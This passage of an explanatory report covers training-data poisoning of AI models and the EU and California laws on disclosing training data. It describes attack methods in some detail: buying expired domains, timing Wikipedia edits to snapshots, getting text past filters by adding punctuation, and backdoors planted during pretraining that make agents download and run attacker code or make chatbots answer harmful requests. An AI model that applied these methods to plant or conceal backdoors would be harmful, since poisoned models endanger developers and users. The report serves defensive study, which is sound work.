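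Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker with enough money could train a private surrogate and might get past their defence, PubDef. The attacker would need a suitable training set, but could assemble one and label it by querying the target. If the target's data is public, withholding the dataset's name is unlikely to prevent this, and PubDef then relies mostly on the attacker lacking the skill or the budget.

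## Does hiding the dataset prevent poisoning?

Hiding the dataset does little to prevent poisoning when the data is public. An outsider can edit or publish web pages without knowing which developers will collect them. In experiments, a few hundred planted documents were enough to give language models a simple backdoor. The attacker's main difficulty is getting planted text collected and past the developer's filters. Unpredictable filters and collection times make that harder, even if everyone knows the sources.

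### The stored copy and the public source

An intruder or a dishonest employee can alter a developer's stored copy of the data. The developer can limit who can change the files, and use checksums and similar records to detect changes. These measures don't help if someone poisoned the material at its public source before the developer collected it, because the developer would then be protecting an exact copy of the poisoned data.

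Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, upload code to GitHub or start a website, whether or not a developer keeps its dataset confidential. Confidentiality can only leave an attacker unsure where and when to plant material. Even then, an attacker who wants to reach language models can safely guess that their training data includes Wikipedia and Common Crawl.

### Web addresses that change hands

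*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two weaknesses that could let an attacker get material into the large datasets that many developers share. One is in datasets made of links, and the other is in snapshots of Wikipedia.

Publishers often release image datasets as links because distributing the images themselves would be expensive and could raise copyright and privacy problems. By the time someone downloads the images, perhaps years later, some website owners have stopped paying for their domain names. Anyone can buy those names and put different images at the old addresses.

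For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each of the ten datasets the researchers studied. The table shows how many images that is, and how many an attacker could control for $1,000.

| Dataset | Images | Controlled for $60 | Controlled for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 747 million | About 75,000 | About 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | About 41,000 | About 200,000 |
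| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | About 1,200 | About 14,000 |

COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out. Its publisher had spent nearly a year collecting the links, and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether so few images could do harm by replacing images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP-style model on the result. They replaced 1,000 images for each target, about 0.00025% of the dataset. The model gave the attacker's chosen label to six of ten target pictures. In a second test, the poisoned data caused a filter for explicit images to flag nine of ten harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack on LAION-400M or a smaller dataset, and found none.

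After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six datasets added a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, for each image. A user's software can compare the codes and discard any image that has changed. Many users may prefer not to, because this also discards images that a website has only resized. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

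This attack does rely on dataset information, since the attacker needs the list of links to know which domains to buy. But the publisher has to release that list for anyone else to use the dataset. A developer who trains on LAION-400M without disclosing it gains no protection, because anyone who downloads from those domains after the purchase gets the attacker's images.

### Wikipedia snapshots

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live site and offers regular snapshots of all its articles instead. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to be in a snapshot. But an attacker who knows when the snapshot will reach an article can make the edit just beforehand, and it will stay in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live site.

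Carlini and colleagues found that these times were easy to predict. Wikipedia began its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, announced when each one started, and copied the articles in order of their identification numbers. The whole process took nearly a day and ran at a similar speed each time. If the previous snapshot started at time *s₀* and reached article *i* at time *sᵢ*, and the new one starts at *t₀*, it should reach the article at about

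*tᵢ* ≈ *t₀* + (*sᵢ* − *s₀*)

Wikipedia does not publish *sᵢ*, but the researchers estimated it by checking which edits appeared in the previous snapshot. Most of their predictions for the next snapshot were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

They combined these predictions with 18 months of records on how quickly editors reverted changes, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, or over 400,000 of the about 6.5 million it had at the time. Wikipedia would probably block the attacker long before then, since it limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts. In 22 of the 35 smaller editions studied in other languages, the attacker could poison a larger share of articles than in English.

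Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied only 0.04% of the pretraining mix for Olmo 3, Ai2's fully documented model. Poisoning 6.5% of that text would affect about 160 million tokens, or 0.003% of the mix. Some attacks need far less poisoned data than this.

### How many documents does an attacker need?

Attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned samples regardless of a language model's size, according to an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute for data science and AI). Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. For the study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models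 from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). The larger models got proportionally more data, up to 260 billion tokens.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

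The attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The same pattern appeared in two more tests. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a finished chatbot so that the trigger made it answer harmful requests. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

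Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does limited harm, and the largest training run used less than a twentieth as many tokens as Olmo 3's pretraining. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex task such as stealing data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

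Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and whether it would survive later training. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of mostly clean web text, then trained them on clean data to operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the model download and run a program from the attacker's website. In the most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", which could come up in ordinary work at Anthropic. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

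The attack was much weaker with fewer documents. Hu and colleagues tested several amounts of poison on the largest model, using a different trigger, a rare string of symbols. The model produced the command on 20% of prompts when trained with about 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.8% with about 50,000, and 1.4% with 2,500. The last two figures come from single training runs and are too close to show which amount was more effective. But 2,500 is ten times the number of documents that reliably produced gibberish, so the earlier finding does not apply to this behaviour. A success rate of 1.4% could still matter if thousands of people used the model.

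An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, without a trigger, faces a different problem. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with varying shares *ε* of corrupted data and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase roughly followed

*Δ* ≈ *C* *εᵃ*

where *C* and *a* depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. Here the share of poisoned data determines the damage, so a saboteur has to plant more material as training sets grow.

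### Does the attacker need to know the dataset?

If a small, fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model and most developers train on the same web pages, an attacker should not need to know anyone's exact dataset. They could plant the documents where Common Crawl is likely to find them and wait for a developer to train on them. Hu and colleagues designed their attack for an attacker who knows nothing about the rest of the training data, the model's design or its later training.

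However, both they and Souly et al. put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. In its summary of the 250-document study, Anthropic argued that attackers are limited mainly by how hard it is to get material into a dataset, rather than by how many documents they need. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer instead of adding more pages.

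*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how hard this step is for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers inserted the comments into Common Crawl's saved copies of pages, then processed those pages with the tools and filters that Ai2 had published for Olmo 3's data.

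| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most would have no comment section, so the attacker would post a little over 6,000 comments. Software could do this, although real websites may block some of the comments. The estimate is based on pages that Common Crawl had already saved. An attacker would probably have to try more, because they cannot be sure which pages the next crawl will include.

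Some people are already feeding bad data to crawlers without targeting a particular model. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to serve AI crawlers a stream of faulty text and code. Other website owners use tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless series of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, Hugging Face's cleaned web corpus.

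These tools show that people who know nothing about a developer's dataset can get material into public corpora. They are weak evidence of danger to models, because 564 documents are a tiny share of the hundreds of billions in Common Crawl. Poison Fountain's output contains many different errors instead of one repeated trigger, so any damage probably depends on how large a share of the data it makes up.

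### Filters and later training

Filtering is a serious obstacle to poisoning, but its effect varies greatly with the kind of poison. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes training texts constructed to teach a model a secret response without containing it. A standard quality classifier rated all of these texts as low quality, so a developer who filtered with it would have removed them. However, the researchers had not tried to make the texts look natural.

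Poison that looks natural is harder to remove. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found that 66.5% of the documents contained invented facts, misused functions or faulty logic. Yet 93.6% of the project's code passed a public set of filters for training data, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The filters mainly check the code's form and do not test whether it works. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) reports a similar weakness in fine-tuning, where selecting high-quality examples reduced the amount of poison but did not reliably keep it out.

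Removing duplicates helps little if the attacker varies the text. It made no difference in the experiment by Graf and colleagues, probably because each comment was on a different page. Poison Fountain generates new text for each request, and 98% of the 2,000 responses that Zhang and colleagues collected were unique.

An attacker who knows the filtering rules can adapt to them. Only 16.4% of the text from one tarpit survived filtering, but 91.9% survived after Zhang and colleagues added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. Public filters often remove lines without closing punctuation, so anyone who reads the rules could make this change. Attackers can also test their text against published filters before posting it. Undisclosed filters prevent such testing, but only to the extent that they differ from the public ones. Graf and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured how much attackers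 gain from knowing an open developer's full process.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, such as that one company's products are better than another's. An outsider who doesn't know whether a developer rewrites its data therefore cannot tell which kinds of poison will get through.

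Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether later clean training removes the effects of poisoning. Graf and colleagues planted text favouring one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the preference for the favoured brand by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 points after fine-tuning on clean conversations. Smaller models kept more of the effect. Hu and colleagues instead found that backdoors survived clean training and were strongest in the largest model. They suggest that clean training may teach a model to use its tools without correcting what it wrongly learned about when to run a particular command. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different later training, so neither result necessarily holds for a commercial chatbot.

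Adding clean data does not reliably undo poisoning either. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data gradually weakened their language-switching backdoor, but *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with other data can strengthen the poison's effect.

### Unpredictable collection times

Keeping the timing of a snapshot secret can protect a known source if someone is already correcting malicious changes to it. The Wikipedia attack works because the attacker only has to keep an edit in place briefly. If Wikipedia copied its articles in a random order, the attacker would not know when to make the edit and would have to keep it in place until the snapshot reached that article.

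Carlini and colleagues calculated how much this would help. If editors take an average time *d* to remove a malicious edit and the snapshot takes a total time *T*, the protected share of articles is about

1 − *d*/*T*

For English Wikipedia, *d* was about 2.5 hours, so snapshotting articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them. An attacker who knew that Wikipedia was the source and that the order was random still could not predict when a particular article would be captured.

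A random order also works well as a key in Kerckhoffs's sense. Wikipedia could easily generate a new one for every snapshot and would have to keep it secret only until the snapshot was complete.

Delaying the snapshot could protect more articles without secrecy. Wikipedia could copy an article, wait a day, and then apply any corrections trusted editors had made since. Carlini and colleagues estimated that giving editors a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits they catch from 50% to 90%. They told Wikipedia about the attack and suggested both defences.

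Both defences depend on editors noticing the change. An attacker could choose articles that few people watch, make subtle changes that look correct, or use many accounts to restore edits that others remove. Random timing also does not protect against poisoned material on websites that the attacker owns, including expired domains they have bought, because it can stay there indefinitely.

A developer who uses Wikipedia's official snapshots cannot randomise the order in which pages are saved, but can avoid announcing in advance which snapshot it will use. An attacker who wanted to be sure of reaching that developer would then have to repeat the edits for every snapshot, and the risk of a ban would grow each time. Developers who run their own crawlers can vary both when they visit a site and the order in which they save its pages.

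## How much dataset information must developers disclose by law?

The European Union and California both require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but neither requires a list of individual records or the exact proportions of each source. The largest companies have posted summaries that are vaguer than the European rules call for, and copyright lawsuits have exposed some sources in more detail. Attackers could guess most of this information or find it elsewhere. The main exceptions concern companies that fine-tune someone else's model, especially on sensitive data.

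### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model (roughly, a foundation model) in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, even if the model is open source. They must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. How much they must disclose depends on where the data came from.

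| Type of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link, and a general description of the rest |
| Pages the provider crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of site, and the domain names that supplied the most content |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
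| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| User data | Whether the provider used any, and which products it came from |
| Synthetic data | The names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market, and information about any others |
| Anything else, such as examples written by paid staff | A description |

A provider must name each large public dataset it used, meaning one that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type, such as text, that the provider used. A provider with Olmo 3's training mix would therefore have to name Common Crawl but not Wikipedia. For pages it crawled itself, a provider must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Providers do not have to list the domains in Common Crawl, because it counts as a public dataset.

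On the form, developers also report the total size of each type of data, but only as one of three ranges. For text, the middle range, 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, is wide enough to include the training datasets of both GPT-2 and Olmo 3.

The Commission chose this level of detail partly to protect trade secrets. Providers don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources, the individual works, or how they select data to make the model more capable. They must describe, in general terms, how they remove illegal content and respect copyright holders' opt-outs. The Commission also recommends, but does not require, that they tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped a particular website.

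Providers must publish the summary by the time they release the model. For models released before 2 August 2025, they have until 2 August 2027 and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems (National Law Review, July 2026) but did not delay enforcement of the summary rules.

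### What providers have published in Europe

Few providers complied quickly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes an exhaustive search that had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the researchers could find none. Four of these models were IBM's, although IBM had met every data indicator in the voluntary *Index*.

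The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. The French company Pleias and the Swiss Apertus project, both of which build open models, received some of the highest grades. Summaries for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta received grades between C+ and D+.

The summary for one of OpenAI's leading models shows what a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness look like. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names a single public dataset, Common Crawl, without specifying which snapshots the company used. Where the form asks for domain names, OpenAI listed kinds of website, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. Asked whether it had licensed any data, OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than "yes" or "no" and wrote about "broad partnerships".

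Some answers were more specific. OpenAI said that it had collected some of the data as late as 6 August 2026, and that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had generated some of the synthetic data. It also said that it uses a US government list of piracy sites to help decide which websites to exclude.

Other companies left similar gaps. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider listed the websites it crawled, and that most did not specify which version of Common Crawl they used. The lab says the AI Office is investigating compliance, so regulators may still demand more. For now, the template is a better guide to what the law requires than the summaries are.

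### California's law

California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the California Civil Code, has required developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets since 1 January 2026. It covers systems released to the public since 2022 and lists 12 topics. Developers must give:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether they bought or licensed them
- the number of data points, which can be a range
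- whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material
- whether and why they cleaned or modified the data
- when they collected the data and first used it.

The remaining topics include the kinds of data and the use of synthetic data. The law also applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system, which can include fine-tuning it (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law sets no penalty of its own, but the state could probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

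OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in one short page and names no datasets. OpenAI wrote that it uses public data, data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data, amounting to "trillions of tokens". The company added that some of this data may be copyrighted or personal.

OpenAI wrote on that page that it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021, although it had announced GPT-2 in 2019. It may have meant only the systems that the law covers. But its European summary for GPT-6 Astra gives a crawling period that starts in March 2013, before OpenAI existed. The company may have included pages that someone else had saved, though it doesn't explain this in either document.

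Other developers were also vague. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, named only broad categories such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many smaller developers to model their summaries on those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

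### xAI's case against California

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, a day before it posted its own summary, and then asked the court to suspend enforcement against it. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that its datasets' sources, sizes and cleaning methods are trade secrets. They are valuable because competitors don't know them, it wrote, and it takes care to keep them confidential. Forcing xAI to publish them would therefore take its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids.

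xAI extended this argument to public data. It argued that many developers might collect legal texts from the courts' own websites, but a developer that also thought of using Justia, a free legal site, could gain an advantage. It cited an earlier ruling that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret.

The attempts to rebuild CLIP's dataset give this argument some support, because the rebuilders benefited from knowing that OpenAI had limited the number of images per search term. But California requires developers to disclose only whether and why they processed their data, so OpenAI could have complied without revealing that limit.

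On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle but found xAI's claims too general. xAI had acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap. It had not alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

xAI also argued that the law violates its right to free speech by compelling it to publish particular information. California replied that the summaries are factual disclosures about a product, which face a less demanding constitutional test. Bernal thought the state was probably right about the test, because the summaries help people choose between AI systems. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but to suspend enforcement it had to show that it was likely to win. He also found it too early to accept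 xAI's complaint that terms such as "dataset" are too vague, and noted that xAI used the word without difficulty itself.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. xAI told the court that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals, while the state responded that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported California. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues that large technology companies control what the public knows about their AI systems, and that such laws help people make informed decisions. The law remains in force in the meantime.

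### What copyright lawsuits reveal

A copyright lawsuit can force a developer to reveal far more than either law requires. In a stage called discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The other side's lawyers see this material first, and some of it becomes public when they quote it in court or a judge relies on it in a ruling.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued over the use of their books. In his June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books in 2021 and 2022 from Books3, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. For the later settlement, the parties compiled a list of about 480,000 works that authors could search. A book's presence on the list shows that Anthropic downloaded it, but not that Anthropic trained a particular model on it.

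Judges also restrict who can see training data. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, another case brought by authors, a September 2024 order let the authors' lawyers and experts inspect OpenAI's training data on a secured computer without internet access. xAI cited this order as evidence that courts treat such data as confidential. The restrictions keep the data from the public and competitors while letting the authors look for their own books.

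### The detail required at each level

The two laws require different amounts of detail at the four levels of dataset information.

| Level | European template | California |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Large public datasets and top crawled domains by name, but not licensed datasets | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Version or collection date | Crawling period and latest month of collection | Collection period and date of first use |
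| Proportions and filters | Size in three ranges, and a general account of how the provider removes illegal content | Number of data points, and whether and why the developer cleaned them |
| Individual records | None | None |

Even if the developer filled in every field properly, an outsider could not reconstruct the exact dataset from either summary. Copyright holders have the most reason to want information about individual records, but in December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell them whether their works are in a training set, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

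### Does disclosure help attackers?

The legal arguments have mostly been about competitors. xAI claimed that only rivals would benefit from California's summaries, and the Commission weighed disclosure against trade secrets rather than security. But advice from the NCSC and MITRE suggests a security objection too. A summary puts sources, dates and crawler names in one place, so an attacker doesn't have to piece them together.

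The list of crawled domains would probably be the most useful part for poisoning. An attacker could search it for sites that accept comments or domain names that are about to expire. However, providers can wait until they release a model to publish the list, and by then they have usually finished collecting the model's training data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated about four weeks after the last collection date it gives. Anything planted in response would be too late for that model, although it might reach the next one if OpenAI crawled the same sites again.

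A website owner who knows a crawler's name could show poisoned pages to that crawler and normal pages to everyone else. But well-behaved crawlers already identify themselves to each site they visit, and site owners need the name to opt out. OpenAI publishes its crawlers' names and network addresses for this reason.

A more serious concern is that the European form requires a company to name the original, or parent, model if it modifies a general-purpose model so heavily that it becomes a provider itself. The NCSC warns against disclosing this information about parent models. The argument for requiring it is that the company's summary covers only the data it added, so readers need the parent's name to find out about the rest.

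California's law could expose people whose records are in a small, sensitive dataset. Suppose a chain of clinics fine-tunes a chatbot on its patients' letters and offers it to the public. The chain would have to disclose where the letters came from and that they contain personal information. An attacker would learn from this that the chatbot is worth testing for vulnerability to membership inference or data extraction. The chain would not have to name any patients or describe the layout of the letters. It could also remove the personal details before training, and patients would have good reason to want to know if it hadn't.

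## How do developers restrict access to the training pipeline?

Developers can give each person and program only the permissions it needs, record every change to the data, and check that files are unchanged before training on them. These controls also work on public data, because they can protect the developer's copy from tampering even if anyone can read the original. They cannot detect material that was already harmful when the developer collected it. Government agencies recommend these controls, but mostly in voluntary guidance that draws on general security practice rather than on tests of training pipelines.

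### Access at each step

OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of its AI Exchange, recommends dividing the development environment into separate areas and giving people access only to the ones they work in. Developers can usually test ordinary software with fake records, but a model has to learn from real data, so the development systems may hold some of a company's most sensitive information.

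The table follows web pages through a typical pipeline.

| Step | What needs access | What could go wrong | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The crawler, to add new files | An attacker takes over the crawler and alters saved pages | Permission to add files but not change them, and a record of each source |
| Cleaning and labelling | The cleaning program, engineers who edit its code, and labellers | Someone weakens a filter or mislabels examples | Code review, and limits on each labeller |
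| Storage | A few administrators | Someone changes or deletes files | Checksums, logs and earlier versions |
| Training | The training program, to read one approved dataset | A malicious software library alters the data or the model | A separate account, and a check before training starts |
| Saving the weights | The training program, to save a new model | Someone swaps the file before release | A checksum of the approved weights |

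The crawler is especially exposed because it handles files from strangers. If it has permission only to add files, an attacker who takes it over can add bad pages but cannot alter pages already stored. The cleaning program should save its output separately so the original pages remain available for comparison. The program's code needs as much protection as the data, because an engineer who loosens a filter can let in poisoned pages without changing any data files.

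Training programs often run software written by outsiders. OWASP warns that a malicious component could read the training data or change the model. Cutting the training program off from the internet would make it harder for such a component to send anything out. OWASP also recommends recording a checksum of the approved weights after training and checking the weights against it before deployment. This detects a swapped file, but preventing theft requires separate controls on the finished model.

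Some companies prevent their own staff from reading the training data. *What can Data-Centric AI Learn from Data and ML Engineering?* (Polyzotis and Zaharia, 2021) gives the example of a model that completes text in a messaging app. Because the messages are private, only the programs that train and run such a model may read them, while engineers work from summary statistics or synthetic examples. Other teams let staff view some records for a specific reason, such as investigating an error, and log every access. Developers have little reason to stop staff from reading public text, but they still have good reason to stop most staff from changing it.

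### Least privilege in NIST's draft

Least privilege means giving each person, program or service only the access its task needs. It is control AC-06 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. NIST is writing "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to AI, and in January 2026 it circulated an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. NIST (2026) gives as examples a system that forecasts when equipment will fail and one that screens job applicants.

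Under AC-06, NIST advises organisations to identify the minimum rights that users, services, models and pipelines need. It suggests giving training pipelines, the services that run models, and monitoring programs each a separate identity. It also suggests giving service accounts, which programs use to log in, access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

For the equipment example, the permissions might look like this. The details are invented.

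| Account | Raw sensor data | Cleaned data | New models | Live model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning program | Read | Add new versions | None | None |
| Training pipeline | None | Read one version | Add | None |
| Prediction service | None | None | None | Run |
| Monitoring program | None | None | None | Read its predictions |

If an intruder steals the monitoring program's password, its permissions let them see the model's predictions but not alter the training data. If all four programs shared one account, the intruder could alter the data, and the log would not show which program they had stolen the password from. Separate accounts also let the company shut off the stolen account without stopping the other programs.

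NIST expects permissions to change during a model's life. The training pipeline in this example could lose access to the cleaned data as soon as training ends and regain it when the company next updates the model.

The outline adds only a little to existing advice. AC-06 is already in the standard set of controls that NIST assumes these organisations have in place. NIST proposes new explanatory text for it but no new requirement, and asks organisations only to "consider" separate identities. NIST also proposes to include controls on software and data integrity, provenance, and who can make changes, but the outline does not yet advise on applying them to AI.

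NIST planned to publish a full draft by the end of June 2026, but the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), was last updated on 20 October and lists nothing newer than the January outline. That day, NIST changed "Securing AI Systems" in the project's name to "Super Intelligence Systems" because an executive order had told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST left earlier documents unchanged.

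Two other publications may matter more to companies that train models. NIST plans a separate overlay for AI developers. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft new edition of its guide to attacks on machine learning, with comments open until 18 December. The January outline uses the 2025 edition to match controls to attacks, so NIST may have to revise those matches.

### Checking that data has not changed

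The cryptographic hashes that protect linked image datasets also work as checksums for a developer's stored files. A hash function turns a file into a short code, and it is impractical to create a different file with the same code. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a code that starts with 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3. The developer calculates the code when a file arrives and again before training, and a different code shows that the file has changed. The check works even if an attacker has seen the file, so it works as well on Wikipedia as on private records.

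An intruder who can replace both a file and its stored checksum can make the change undetectable by a checksum comparison. A digital signature helps prevent this. The person responsible for the data signs the checksum with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file hasn't changed since. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends signing the original data and having anyone who revises it sign the new version. The private key must stay secret, but the developer can replace it much more easily than a dataset.

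The NCSC recommends version control tools that record who changed what in the data and when, let colleagues review a change before it takes effect, and can restore an earlier version. It notes that datasets often change for good reasons, which makes malicious changes harder to spot.

Restoring the data does not repair a model that has already learned from a bad version. The developer has to retrain it or go back to an earlier model, and so needs to know which version of the data each model used. Polyzotis and Zaharia reported in 2021 that several machine-learning platforms already tracked this.

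Provenance records show where data came from and what happened to it afterwards. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) says that records for training data should include at least its source, such as a web address, and when the developer obtained it. If researchers later discover that a website served poisoned pages during the first week of June, the developer can use them to check whether it collected any of those pages. The NSA also recommends keeping a signed ledger that staff can add to but not edit, so that nobody can secretly alter the records.

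A complete provenance record contains much of the dataset information that the NCSC warns against publishing. Developers who want to keep their sources or filters confidential therefore have to restrict access to the record, even if all the data is public.

Cleaning complicates integrity checks because removing spam from a file or cropping an image changes the file's checksum. The NSA recommends storing each permanent change as a new entry with a description. The new checksum can show that nobody altered the cleaned file afterwards, but not that the cleaning program worked properly. To test that, the developer can rerun the recorded code on the original file and compare the results, provided the code always produces the same output.

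### What a checksum catches and misses

Suppose a crawler saves 10,000 web pages in one file on 3 March, and the developer stores a signed checksum. On 20 March, an intruder adds a trigger phrase to one of the pages. The training program recalculates the checksum on 1 April, finds a mismatch, and stops. The developer restores the original file and checks the logs to find which account made the change. The NSA similarly recommends abandoning the training run and auditing the whole database when a database fails its check.

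If the page was already poisoned when the crawler saved it, the checksum covers the poisoned version. Every later check therefore passes, and restoring the original file also restores the poison.

The NSA acknowledges that web crawls have no trusted original to compare against. It suggests accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. This might work for pictures of famous landmarks, but it would exclude a lot of good material that appears on only one site.

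For datasets made of links, a publisher can provide checksums of the images as they were when it made the list. A developer might download the images two years after the dataset's release, for example, and use the checksums to reject any that have changed, though this would also reject images with harmless changes.

| What happened to the image | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 540,000 | Kept |
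| Website resized or compressed it | 359,000 | Discarded |
| Attacker replaced it | 1,000 | Discarded |
| No longer online | 100,000 | Unavailable |

The check removes every malicious image, but it also discards 359 harmless ones for each malicious one. The developer loses 40% of the images that were still online. Real losses can be higher, as they were for the 2018 dataset that Carlini and colleagues checked.

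The same researchers found that 1,000 replaced images can be enough for an attack, so skipping the check to keep more data is risky. The NSA tells developers to discard anything that fails the check. A looser comparison that ignored resizing would keep many harmless images, but it might also let through a picture that an attacker had changed only slightly.

### How the guidance compares

The joint guidance, the UK code and the NCSC's principles overlap, but they emphasise different controls.

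| Topic | Joint guidance | UK code | NCSC principles |
|---|---|---|---|
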